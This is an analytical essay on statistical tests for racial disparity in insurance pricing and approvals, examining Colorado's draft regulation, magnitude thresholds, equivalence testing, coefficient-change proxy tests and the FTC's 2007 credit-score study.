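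If the price formula involves no chance, uncertainty about the gap must come from another source. Huang and Hooker assume that the profiles in the audit are random draws from a larger population, so a different draw would have given a different gap. This assumption fits an auditor who requests quotes for a random sample of customers. But Colorado's draft would require insurers to test everyone who has applied since the insurer began using external data, so there is no larger group of past applicants to sample from.

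Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, point out that when researchers observe every member of a population, they know the difference between two groups' averages with certainty, so its standard error should be zero. If an insurer knows its applicants' race and approved 90% of all its White applicants and 84% of all its Black applicants, the gap in its past decisions is exactly 6 percentage points, even if a significance test gives a p-value of 0.057.

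When the tested files are a random sample from a finite population, the standard error of the gap shrinks as the sample covers more of that population. The usual variance is multiplied by the share of files left untested, so testing a random 75% of each group's files multiplies the variance by 25% and halves the standard error. Testing every file reduces the standard error to zero.

A p-value for the entire book therefore needs another interpretation. One can treat past applicants as a sample from an imaginary larger population that also includes future applicants. The p-value then helps to judge whether the insurer's rules would produce a gap again. This is useful for deciding whether to change a model, but it assumes that future applicants will resemble past ones. It also usually assumes that applicants are independent. If relatives apply together or an agent brings in many similar customers,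 the ordinary standard error can be too small.

Chance can also enter through the assignment of a treatment. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) gives the example of a researcher who observes every purchase in a grocery store but remains uncertain about an effect because the treatment was randomly assigned. An insurer could face the same uncertainty if it randomly sent applicants to an old or a new model. It would know every decision but not how each applicant would have fared under the other model. This uncertainty applies to the effect of switching models, but it does not carry over easily to a racial gap because nobody randomly assigns race.

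When an insurer infers race, testing its whole book does not give it the exact gap, because it does not know for certain which applicants were Black. The ordinary p-value does not measure that uncertainty, since it is calculated as if the inferred labels were correct.

Colorado's first step, the test for statistical significance, makes more sense for predicting future gaps than for describing past ones. A small insurer with a 6-point gap may reasonably wait for more data before replacing its model, since the gap might not recur. But the act's definition of unfair discrimination covers outcomes that the use of external data has already produced, and a high p-value is a poor reason not to examine them.

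## How large a gap must be

With enough policies, even a gap of a few cents is statistically significant, so a test also needs a threshold for the gap's size. A regulator that sets one has to decide how to measure the gap and how large a gap to tolerate. The choice among common measures can change which insurer has the largest disparity.

### Measures that disagree

Here are four measures for a yes-or-no outcome, applied to three invented insurers:

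| White and Black approval rates | 95% and 91% | 40% and 34% | 10% and 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gap (White approval rate minus Black approval rate) | 4 points | **6 points** | 3 points |
| Approval ratio (Black approval rate ÷ White approval rate) | 0.96 | 0.85 | **0.70** |
| Denial ratio (Black denial rate ÷ White denial rate) | **1.80** | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Odds ratio (Black odds of denial ÷ White odds of denial) | **1.88** | 1.29 | 1.48 |
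| Colorado's 5-point threshold | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Approval ratio of at least 0.80 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The bold figures mark the largest disparity on each measure. The insurer with approval rates of 95% and 91% looks almost fair by its approval ratio, yet it denies Black applicants nearly twice as often as White applicants. When an insurer approves almost everyone, even a large relative difference in denials barely changes the approval ratio. The odds ratio avoids this problem because it describes the same disparity whether it is calculated for denials (1.88) or approvals (0.53, the reciprocal).

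The percentage-point gap can be used to calculate how many people the disparity affects. An insurer with a 4-point gap and 1,000 Black applicants denies 40 more of them than it would at the White denial rate. The denial ratio measures how much more likely a Black applicant is to be denied than a White applicant. For an insurer that approves most applicants, using both measures is more informative than using the approval ratio.

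For premiums, the analyst can express the gap as a percentage or as a standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. If Black customers pay 6 cents more per $1,000 of cover and the average rate is $1.20, the gap is 5%. The SMD for that same gap is 0.10 if the standard deviation is 60 cents and 0.50 if it is 12 cents. An insurer that covers people of all ages will tend to have a low SMD because its prices vary widely. The SMD is useful for comparing models that score people on different scales, but a percentage or dollar figure is closer to what customers lose.

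### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the size of a gap is the four-fifths rule from employment law, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission included in its guidelines on how employers select staff (EEOC, 1978). Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group.

The four-fifths rule compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate, which may not be the rate for White applicants. Suppose an insurer approves 96% of API applicants, 90% of White applicants and 75% of Black applicants. The Black rate is 83% of the White rate but 78% of the API rate, so the insurer fails the rule, though it would pass if the comparison were with White applicants. Colorado's draft instead compares every group with White customers.

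The guidelines treat 80% as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made the applicant pool unusual.

Most life insurers would find the four-fifths rule lenient. An insurer that approves 90% of White applicants could approve as few as 72% of Black applicants and still pass, although it would be denying 28% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants. Colorado's 5-point threshold is stricter than the four-fifths rule whenever the White approval rate is above 25%. A ratio of 0.80 applied to prices would let an insurer charge one group 25% more than another, since 1 ÷ 0.80 is 1.25.

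The rule's future in employment law is uncertain. In a June 9 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). By October, the commission had submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. Withdrawal would not change state insurance law, but insurers that use 0.80 as a benchmark could no longer cite a current federal rule for it.

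### Colorado's two thresholds

The Colorado Division of Insurance gives no reason in its draft for choosing either 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums.

The two thresholds allow very different harms. For an insurer with 1,000 Black applicants, a gap just under 5 points means almost 50 more people without cover. For 1,000 customers who each pay about $600 a year, a gap just under 5% means each pays almost $30 more a year, or almost $600 more over a 20-year policy. Huang and Hooker suggest that future work could base tolerances on what excess premiums cost consumers.

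The approval threshold also allows large relative differences when denials are rare. An insurer that denies 1% of White applicants and 5% of Black applicants passes because the gap is 4 points, even though it denies Black applicants five times as often.

The premium threshold is hard to apply because of its wording. The draft asks whether "the premium rate" is at least 5% above the average for all policies, which allows at least two readings. In the earlier example, where the White rate is $1.17, the Black rate is $1.25 and the average is $1.20, they give different results:

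- **Compare the Black rate with the overall average.** The Black rate is 4.2% higher, so the insurer can stop.
- **Compare the gap between Black and White rates with the overall average.** The 8-cent gap is 6.7% of $1.20, so the insurer must continue.

The first reading follows the sentence that sets the threshold. The second fits the sentences after it, which refer to the "difference in premium rate". Huang and Hooker use the second reading.

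The first reading also gives an insurer more leeway when a group makes up more of its customers, because the group's own premiums raise the average. Suppose all customers are Black or White:

| Black customers' share of policies | How much more than White customers they must pay to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 31% |

A third group can also raise the average. If 40% of customers are White and pay $1.00, 30% are Black and pay $1.08, and 30% are Hispanic and pay $1.20, the average is $1.084. Black customers pay slightly less than that, even though they pay 8% more than White customers.

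It is also unclear whether "all policies" includes those the insurer issued without external data. Suppose the tested policies average $1.20, but the insurer also sells expensive policies to older people through traditional underwriting, raising the overall average to $1.50. To reach the threshold, a group would have to pay more than $1.57, which is 31% above the average for the tested policies. Dividing the adjusted gap by White customers' average rate on the tested policies would avoid all these problems.

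### Thresholds in the Upstart reports

Lenders have more experience with magnitude thresholds than insurers do. One set of public reports describes how thresholds were chosen and used at Upstart, an online lending platform whose machine-learning model considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that using education could disadvantage communities of color. The two groups and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

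Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) treated a gap as large enough to matter if the approval ratio was below 0.90 or the standardized mean difference (SMD) for interest rates was above 0.30. If the gap was also statistically significant at the 0.05 level, the firm would look for a less discriminatory model. The firm wrote that many financial institutions use the same thresholds internally.

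The monitor chose 0.90 over 0.80 because automated models are easier to fix than most hiring procedures. A lender can change a model's inputs and measure the effect on accuracy and disparity, whereas an employer may struggle to tell whether a different hiring test would work. A stricter threshold leads to more searches for alternatives, but each search is more likely to find a workable one than it would be in hiring.

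The firm also explained why a lender should not act on every significant gap, however small. Suppose a new model would raise the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lower the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a magnitude threshold, the slight loss for women could block the large improvement for Black applicants.

Relman Colfax measured raw gaps, without control variables. It argued that controlling for a legitimate risk score would assume that no equally accurate score has a smaller disparity. A raw gap is suitable here because the result only determines whether to search for such a score.

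In the first quarter of 2021, only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Women were approved less often than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but none of these gaps exceeded an SMD of 0.30. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Black applicants were still the only group below 0.90 a year later. The firm stressed that such a gap does not prove a violation, and that it often finds such gaps for at least one group in other lenders' models. Upstart called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*).

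A lender's rules can affect which threshold it crosses. Suppose one bank refuses any loan that would need an interest rate above 20%, while another lends at up to 35%. The first bank will deny more high-risk applicants, which may widen its approval gap, while the second will approve more of them at high rates, which may widen its price gap. The monitor based its 2021 test on the Upstart partner with the highest maximum rate, which probably made the approval gap smaller than it would have been at a bank with a lower maximum. Insurers face the same trade-off when they choose between denying applicants and charging them more.

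Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). But because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search method for reducing disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and generally to use an older method between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended the new method for every ratio below 0.90. The parties also did not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose.

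A strict threshold is easier to justify when crossing it only starts a search. For most life insurers, Colorado's threshold is stricter than the monitor's, and the consequences of crossing it are more severe. If an insurer approves 90% of White applicants, the monitor's ratio of 0.90 allows a gap of 9 percentage points, while Colorado allows less than 5. An insurer that crosses Colorado's threshold must then run a variable test, under which a tiny change in a coefficient can be enough to classify its data as unfairly discriminatory.

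### Equivalence testing

Colorado's draft does not include an equivalence test, which would check whether the data can rule out a true gap of 5 points or more. Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where a company may have to show that two drugs are nearly equivalent, not just fail to find a difference between them.

Huang and Hooker adapt the method to insurance prices, and it works the same way for approvals. The regulator first sets a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points in either direction. The analyst then starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least that large, and the insurer passes only if the data reject this assumption. This takes two one-sided tests, one to reject a gap of 5 points or more against Black applicants and one to reject a gap of 5 points or more in their favor. If each test uses a significance threshold of 0.05, the insurer passes when this interval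 lies entirely within the tolerance:

**90% confidence interval = estimated gap ± 1.645 × standard error**

The insurer fails if the whole interval lies outside the tolerance. If the interval crosses the boundary, the verdict is "insufficient information".

Suppose an insurer approves 90% of 20,000 White applicants and 88% of 2,000 Black applicants. The gap is 2 points and its standard error is 0.76 points, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points. The insurer passes, even though the gap is statistically significant. Here are the results for this insurer and four others, all with a White approval rate of 90%:

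| White applicants | Black applicants approved | Gap | 90% interval, in points | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,760 of 2,000 | 2 points | 0.8 to 3.2 | Stop | Pass |
| 20,000 | 1,640 of 2,000 | 8 points | 6.5 to 9.5 | Continue | Fail |
| 20,000 | 1,690 of 2,000 | 5.5 points | 4.1 to 6.9 | Continue | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 84 of 100 | 6 points | −0.1 to 12.1 | Stop | Insufficient information |
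| 2,000 | 90 of 100 | None | −5.1 to 5.1 | Stop | Insufficient information |

Under equivalence testing, the small insurer with a 6-point gap would need more data, because its true gap could be zero or could exceed 12 points.

The choice of tolerance can matter more than the choice of test. Huang and Hooker applied two tolerances to the 34 Illinois insurers and required each company to meet both. One allowed a price gap of 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. The other allowed a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 companies failed, but only because of the 5% tolerance. Using the ratio alone, their intervals would give these verdicts:

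| Verdict | Companies | Example | 90% interval for the price gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 17 | Garrison Property and Casualty | 8% to 11% |
| Insufficient information | 8 | State Farm Mutual | 23% to 27% |
| Fail | 9 | Metropolitan Property and Casualty | 37% to 49% |

Huang and Hooker write that none of the intervals approaches the upper limit of the ratio, but their full results show eight that cross it and nine that lie entirely above it. They also attribute the 0.80 figure to Colorado, but Colorado's draft contains no such threshold. If a regulator adopted both tolerances, the ratio would have no effect, because any gap within 5% is also within 25%.

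### Who has to prove what

In a significance test, the insurer passes unless the data show a gap, so having little data works in its favor. Equivalence testing reverses this burden of proof. Huang and Hooker consider that appropriate because the insurer controls the system being tested. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What the evidence must show | What happens if there is too little data |
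|---|---|---|
| Colorado's draft | A gap that is significant and reaches the magnitude threshold | The insurer stops testing |
| Four-fifths rule | A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's | Agencies may disregard the gap or consider evidence from a longer period |
| Equivalence testing | A gap within the tolerance | The insurer does not pass and needs more data |

The plaintiff in a disparate-impact lawsuit must first show a disparity, but courts disagree about whether it must be large. Relman Colfax's 2021 report cites a 2014 appeals court decision that plaintiffs do not have to prove practical significance, and a 2021 decision by another appeals court that the size of the disparity is a factor. An insurer whose disparity stays below a regulator's threshold could therefore still face a lawsuit in some courts.

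New York leaves most of the work to insurers but softened one requirement. According to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024), the department's proposal would have made insurers demonstrate that their external data did not act as a proxy for a protected class. In the final letter, the department instead asks them to evaluate how closely the data correlate with protected classes and, if they find a correlation, whether a legitimate business need requires the data. An insurer that justifies a disparity but does not initially find a less discriminatory alternative must search again at least once a year.

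The main objection to equivalence testing is that a small insurer could treat everyone equally and still be unable to prove it. The insurer in the table that approved exactly 90% of both groups did not pass. With 100 Black applicants, 2,000 White applicants and a White approval rate of 90%, no result would be good enough. The number of applicants needed for an 80% chance of passing rises quickly as the true gap approaches the 5-point tolerance:

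| True gap | Black applicants needed, with 20 White applicants for each | Years needed at 100 Black applicants a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 320 | 3 |
| 2 points | About 760 | 8 |
| 4 points | About 7,700 | 77 |

This makes the effective standard stricter than 5 points, especially for small companies. An insurer with a true gap of 4 points is within the tolerance but may never have enough applicants to show it.

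Huang and Hooker treat "insufficient information" as a reason to collect more data or follow a procedure agreed in advance, not as a failure, so the objection isn't decisive. A regulator could let a small insurer keep its model in the meantime. The federal employment guidelines also allow evidence from other places where an employer's selection procedure was used in the same way. Similarly, small insurers that buy the same underwriting model from a vendor could pool their results, provided they use the same cutoffs.

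Prices are easier to test because an insurer can run its pricing formula on as many realistic invented customers as it needs. It cannot do this for approvals that depend on an underwriter's judgment, so the problem of small samples is most serious there.

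## Comparing coefficients with and without race

The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft requires an insurer whose gap meets both thresholds to run the variable test. Under this test, an external input counts as a proxy variable if its coefficient changes when race is added to the regression. That inference is reasonable when the outcome is claims. But the draft uses the insurer's own prices or approvals as the outcome, and the test can then flag a harmless input and miss the one that causes the gap.

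### Why a coefficient changes

The life insurer in the earlier $60 example sets its prices from a risk index (*R*) and a credit penalty (*C*). The variable test uses two regressions:

**price = a + b·R + c·C + residual**

**price = a′ + b′·R + c′·C + g·G + residual**

*G* is 1 for Black customers and 0 for White customers, so *g* is the price gap between customers with the same inputs. A third regression, of race itself on the two inputs, explains why *c* and *c′* can differ:

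**G = k + m·R + n·C + residual**

Here *n* is the change in the chance that a customer is Black that goes with one more penalty point, among customers with the same risk index. Substituting this equation for *G* in the second regression gives each penalty point a total effect of *c′* + *g·n*. Everything left over is uncorrelated with the inputs, so this total is also the coefficient in the first regression:

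**c − c′ = g × n**

Leaving race out of the regression changes each input's coefficient by the race coefficient multiplied by that input's coefficient in a regression of race on all the inputs. This formula is exact when the regressions are linear and use the same customers. Huang and Hooker point out that this is omitted-variable bias, with race as the omitted variable.

Suppose half the insurer's customers are Black, and its agents add $20 to every Black customer's premium on top of the formula price. With the averages and variances in the earlier example, the numbers are:

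| | Risk index | Credit penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient with race in the regression | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Coefficient when race is regressed on both inputs | 0.0092 | 0.0200 |
| Change (previous row × $20) | $0.18 | $0.40 |
| Coefficient without race | $3.18 | $2.40 |

Under the draft, only the change in the credit penalty's coefficient counts, because the penalty is external data. The insurer must then fix the penalty and the model that uses it. But the agents add the $20, and they would keep adding it if the insurer stopped using credit data. The penalty's coefficient changed only because people with high penalties are more likely to be Black, and so more likely to pay the agents' surcharge.

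### Any difference at all

In its 2023 letter on the draft, the American Academy of Actuaries objected that "adding variables will change the coefficients and can cause failure". In the formula, the change in a coefficient is the product of two numbers, so it is zero only if one of them is exactly zero. That almost never happens when the numbers are estimated from a limited number of customers.

Suppose the agents do not discriminate but round premiums up or down by a few dollars at random. By luck, Black customers might end up paying 50 cents more than White customers with the same inputs. The credit coefficient would then change by 0.50 × 0.02, or one cent, and the insurer would fail the test. The insurer would fail even if the external data it entered in the regression were a column of random numbers. The outcome could also depend on how many decimal places the insurer reports. The Academy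 offered to help the Division set a threshold for the change but did not propose a figure.

### Logistic coefficients

For approvals, the draft compares coefficients from logistic regressions, which can change even when an input has no relation to race. Suppose a life insurer uses purchase records to see who has a gym membership. It has equal numbers of White and Black applicants, and half of each group are members:

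| Applicants | Approved without a membership | Approved with a membership | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 90% | 6 |
| Black | 20% | 60% | 6 |
| All | 40% | 75% | 4.5 |

Membership multiplies the odds of approval by 6 within each group, but by 4.5 for all applicants together. The coefficient is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so it rises from 1.50 to 1.79 when the analyst adds race. Membership is equally common in both groups, so it cannot stand in for race, but the draft would classify it as unfairly discriminatory.

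Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. It arises because the odds for a mixed group are not an average of the odds for its parts. Approval rates do average out, and membership raises them by 30 percentage points for White applicants, 40 for Black applicants and 35 for everyone together. A linear regression gives 35 points with or without race, and so does the average marginal effect from either logistic regression. The draft already uses marginal effects to measure the approval gap, and comparing them here too would remove the problem.

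### When the regression reproduces the price

The opposite error is more serious, because the test then misses real disparities. In the $60 example without the agents' surcharge, a regression on both inputs reproduces every price, so the race coefficient is zero and the credit penalty's coefficient stays at $2. The penalty passes the test, although it accounts for $30 of the $60 gap. It would pass even if credit history did not predict deaths.

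So for prices, a coefficient can change only if the regression fails to reproduce the insurer's formula. This may happen because an input is missing or because of how the analyst enters the data. Suppose an insurer charges $100 to customers with no late payments, $110 to those with one and $140 to those with two. It has equal numbers of White and Black customers, and half of each group has no late payments. The rest of the White customers have one, and the rest of the Black customers have two.

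| How late payments enter the regression | Coefficient without race | Coefficient with race | Race coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a number | $19.09 for each | $18.00 for each | $6.00 |
| As separate dummies for one and two | $10 for one, $40 for two | The same | $0 |

The prices are the same in both rows and depend only on late payments. The insurer fails if it enters late payments as a number, because a straight line doesn't fit the price list, and passes if it enters them as categories. An insurer with a simple formula can therefore pass despite a large racial gap. An insurer that uses a complicated machine-learning model will almost certainly fail, because no linear regression on the model's inputs will match its prices.

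The credit penalty would count as a proxy under other definitions. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines a proxy as a part of a model that both influences its output and is associated with the protected trait. The credit penalty and the risk index meet both conditions, as would almost any useful predictor that differs between groups. Someone must then decide which proxies are justified, so the method lets the analyst exempt inputs. In one of the study's datasets, the strongest proxy was much weaker after the analysts exempted one input, which suggests that a single input can account for much of the problem.

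Another approach, which Huang and Hooker attribute to du Preez and colleagues, is to measure how well the inputs predict race. This examines only one of the two numbers in the formula, so it can show that the inputs could stand in for race, but not that they do so in a particular insurer's prices.

In its circular letter, New York asks insurers to identify "drivers of disparity", the variables that cause differences in outcomes for protected classes. Huang and Hooker think a comparison of coefficients could meet this request. The $60 example suggests otherwise, because the credit penalty accounts for half the gap but its coefficient doesn't change when race is added.

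### Claims as the outcome

The comparison is much more informative when the outcome is claims. An insurer's formula doesn't determine who crashes a car or dies early, so customers with identical inputs can still differ in cost, and their average cost may differ by race. If it does, and the regression omits race, the coefficients on inputs correlated with race will reflect part of that difference.

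Suppose the life insurer regresses claims on its two inputs and finds that each point of the credit penalty adds $2. At least three explanations fit that result:

| Extra claims of Black customers with the same inputs | Credit coefficient without race | Credit coefficient with race |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $20 | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| $100 | $2.00 | $0 |

In the first case, the penalty predicts claims just as well among customers of the same race, so none of its coefficient comes from acting as a proxy for race. In the middle case, a fifth of the coefficient does. In the last case, the penalty does not predict claims at all among customers of the same race. A race-blind insurer would still charge $2 a point for it, because high penalties are more common among Black customers, who cost more for some reason the insurer has not recorded.

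Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, built a general framework on this comparison. They were concerned with contested inputs, such as ZIP codes and credit scores, which can partly replace a trait that the law forbids a model to use. The analyst adds the forbidden trait to the prediction model and sees how much the coefficients on the contested inputs change. They illustrated the method with data from a US program that profiles unemployed workers, and also proposed a way to correct the predictions.

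This comparison uses a different outcome from Colorado's test. A model of claims or unemployment predicts events outside the company's control, and its coefficients can be wrong, whereas a regression on prices describes what the company has already decided to charge. If the company's claims model included $2 of the credit penalty only because the penalty stood in for race, the price formula now contains that $2, and adding race to a regression on prices will not remove it.

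### The 2007 study of credit scores

The largest test of this kind in insurance is *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a report Congress ordered from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2003. Insurers calculate these scores from late payments, debts, applications for credit and similar records, and use them to predict claims. Congress wanted to know, among other things, whether the scores acted as a proxy for race. Huang and Hooker describe the study as a precedent for Colorado's variable test, but the FTC used claims rather than prices as the outcome.

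Five insurers, which together had 27% of the auto market in 2000, supplied data on policies that were in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The database covered 1.4 million policies. The FTC added the median income of each customer's neighborhood, as well as race and ethnicity from Social Security records, and weighted the data to represent car owners nationally. It sorted customers into ten equal groups by score, then estimated how claims varied between these groups after controlling for age, driving history and other standard factors.

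Within each racial group, customers with lower scores generally had higher claims, though the results were noisy where there were few customers. A score that was purely a stand-in for race would not have shown this pattern.

The FTC then added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the regressions. The table shows claims for the tenth of customers with the lowest scores, as a multiple of claims for the tenth with the highest:

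| Coverage | Without race, ethnicity and income | With them | Black customers' claims relative to White customers', same score and other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other people's property | 1.70 | 1.73 | 0.93 |
| Injuries to other people | 2.20 | 2.10 | 1.29 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 1.26 |
| Comprehensive (theft, fire, hail and so on) | 1.95 | 1.74 | 1.46 |

The pattern fits the formula for the change in a coefficient. For property damage, Black customers had slightly lower claims than White customers with the same inputs, and adding race to the regression slightly increased the effect of a low score. For the other three coverages, Black customers had higher claims, and adding race reduced the effect. The reduction was largest for comprehensive cover, which also had the largest racial difference in claims.

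These regressions multiply factors together, so their coefficients are the logarithms of the numbers in the table. On that scale, when race was added, the coefficient for the lowest scores rose by 3% for property damage and fell by 6% for injuries, 7% for collision and 17% for comprehensive cover. The score would fail Colorado's rule for all four types of cover, including property damage, where it showed no sign of acting as a proxy. The 17% figure is also uncertain because the FTC measured local risk from accidents that damaged other people's property, which is a poor guide to car theft. Race may therefore have been reflecting differences in theft between neighborhoods.

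#### How much of the disparity came from the proxy effect

The change in a coefficient does not directly show how much a score affects each racial group. The FTC therefore predicted every customer's claims with and without the score. Using the score raised predicted claims by an average of 10.0% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered them by an average of 1.6% for White customers and 4.9% for Asian customers.

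The FTC repeated the calculation with the score coefficients from the regressions that included race, ethnicity and income. The increases fell to 8.9% for Black customers and 3.5% for Hispanic customers. By this measure, the proxy effect accounted for about a ninth of the original 10.0% increase for Black customers and a sixth of the increase for Hispanic customers. The rest came from differences in scores that predicted claims within each group.

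Other inputs had proxy effects too. Local accident risk raised Black customers' predicted claims by 5.4% with the ordinary coefficients and by 4.7% with the corrected ones. The corresponding figures were 2.4% and 2.2% for earlier claims, and 0.4% and 0.1% for years with the insurer. A ban on every input with a proxy effect would therefore also prevent insurers from using a driver's own claims history.

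The FTC also tried to build a score with a smaller racial gap. Its baseline model selected 15 variables from 180 in customers' credit records. It then built three alternatives:

| Model | Variables selected | Prediction of claims | Racial differences in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, ethnicity and income included while building the score | 13 of the same 15 | About as good | Nearly the same |
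| Built only on White customers | 7 of the same 15, and the others of similar kinds | About as good | Nearly the same, except that Asian customers scored lower |
| Avoids variables that predict race | Mostly the number and type of accounts, with none directly about late payments | Much worse | Smaller |

A model built only on White customers cannot use credit history as a stand-in for race, since everyone in the data has the same race. It still produced nearly the same scores for Black customers, which is strong evidence that the proxy effect was small in these data. The third alternative reduced the share of Black customers in the lowest tenth of scores from 27% to 14%, but lost much of the score's power to predict claims. The FTC did not rule out that someone could build a better model.

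#### The dispute over the study

Insurers welcomed the report. In PropertyCasualty360's *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007), David Snyder of the American Insurance Association, a trade group, said it confirmed that scores help match prices to individual risk. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) emphasized that Black and Hispanic drivers paid more because of the scores. In a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of downplaying "its own findings about the racial impact" of scoring.

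The two sides mostly answered different questions. The 8.9% supports the insurers' argument that scores predict claims for reasons other than race, and the 10.0% supports the critics' argument that scores raise Black drivers' premiums. The insurers have the better case under a cost standard. Under a disparate-impact standard, however, a real link to claims resolves only part of the complaint, because a less discriminatory alternative might exist.

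The objections to the data are harder to answer. Four of the five commissioners approved the report, but Pamela Jones Harbour dissented, doubting "the integrity of the underlying data set", according to insideARM. The five insurers had supplied the data voluntarily, and had provided the same information for an earlier study of credit scoring. As a check, the FTC obtained the same customers' claims from an industry exchange and found a generally similar pattern for the same year. This check could reveal errors in the claims that insurers reported, but not a biased choice of policies. ChoicePoint, which ran the exchange, had also developed the score being tested.

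In the six months after that year, the link between scores and claims became much weaker for collision cover. The FTC suggested that scores may lose predictive power as they age. It could not establish why scores predict claims. It considered several explanations, including that cautious people manage both money and cars carefully, that people short of money are more likely to claim for minor damage, and that people with low scores drive each car more miles. If mileage is the reason, insurers could measure it directly and rely less on credit. The data are about 25 years old, and both credit records and pricing models have changed since.

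### A threshold for the change

Huang and Hooker propose replacing Colorado's "any difference" criterion with two conditions. The change in a coefficient must be statistically significant and more than 10% of its value in the regression without race. They describe the 10% threshold as a matter of judgment that an auditor should set in advance.

These conditions would keep an input from failing the test over a one-cent change, but they would not fix the test's other faults. In the gym example, the logistic coefficient changes by 19% even though membership has no relation to race. In the $60 example, the coefficient does not change, so the credit penalty would still pass the test.

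They tried the rule on the Illinois auto quotes, where the only possible proxy in the public data was the state's figure for average claims in each area. For each of the 34 companies, they compared the coefficient on that figure with and without the dummy for majority-minority ZIP codes. None of the changes was significant with what they call the standard formula for the standard error, but all 34 were significant with their own formula, and 16 of the changes also exceeded 10%.

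Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of reclassified or identified insurers as 17, but in the full results 34 insurers have a significant change and 16 meet both conditions. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version. The count of 16 depends heavily on the threshold, since a threshold of 7.5% would flag 28 insurers and one of 12% would flag 6. The paper also calls its two-sided cutoff of 1.645 standard errors a 5% test, when it is a 10% test. This doesn't change either count, because the smallest of the 34 changes is 4 standard errors from zero by the paper's formula.

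### Older methods for comparing coefficients

The dispute over the standard error comes down to how the two coefficients vary together. The variance of a difference is:

**variance(c − c′) = variance(c) + variance(c′) − 2 × covariance(c, c′)**

Both regressions use the same customers and the same prices, so a sample that happens to raise one coefficient will usually raise the other. The covariance between the coefficients is then large and positive, and leaving it out makes the standard error of the change far too large. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, Huang and Hooker get a standard error of 0.0245 without the covariance and 0.0021 with it.

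They are right to include the covariance, but their account of earlier practice is misleading. They write that analysts add the two variances "following the logic of the Hausman specification test", but the economist Jerry Hausman's 1978 test subtracts one variance from the other. If the hypothesis being tested is true, one of the two estimates it compares is the most precise available, and the variance of their difference is the larger variance minus the smaller. If the variances are 5 and 4, Hausman's method gives 1, while adding them gives 9 and a standard error three times as large.

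Coefficients from two regressions on the same blood pressure readings would also be correlated, so the problem is not, as Huang and Hooker argue, unique to deterministic prices. In 1995, Clogg, Petkova and Haritou published methods for testing whether a coefficient changes when variables are added, and these methods allow for the correlation. Huang and Hooker do not cite this work. Their result that the usual formula flags no insurers therefore applies to a formula that the older literature had already replaced. It also does not describe Colorado's draft, which uses no standard error for the change and would have flagged the claims variable at all 34 companies.

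The new formula also has a problem. In the $60 example, the regression reproduces every price, so the coefficients are $3 and $2 in any sample and the change is always zero. The standard error of the change should therefore be zero, but the formula as printed generally gives a positive figure because it uses the variation in the prices instead of the variation in the residuals.

The Illinois results show signs of the same problem. If the relationship between race and area claims were known exactly, the change in the claims coefficient would be a fixed multiple of the race coefficient, so both would lie the same number of standard errors from zero. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the race coefficient is about 11 standard errors from zero, but the paper reports 15.73 for the change. Uncertainty about the relationship would normally bring the value for the change below 11. The changes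 may all still be significant, but a regulator should not rely on the published values of *z*.

### What the Illinois flags depend on

Multiplying each published *z* by its standard error recovers the change itself, and dividing by the percentage change gives the original coefficient. For six of the companies:

| Company | Race coefficient | Change in claims coefficient | Claims coefficient without race | Change as a share | Flagged |
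|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.26 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | 0.294 | 0.027 | 0.12 | 22.2% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group Property and Casualty | 0.280 | 0.026 | 0.28 | 9.3% | No |
| State Farm Mutual | 0.222 | 0.020 | 0.28 | 7.4% | No |
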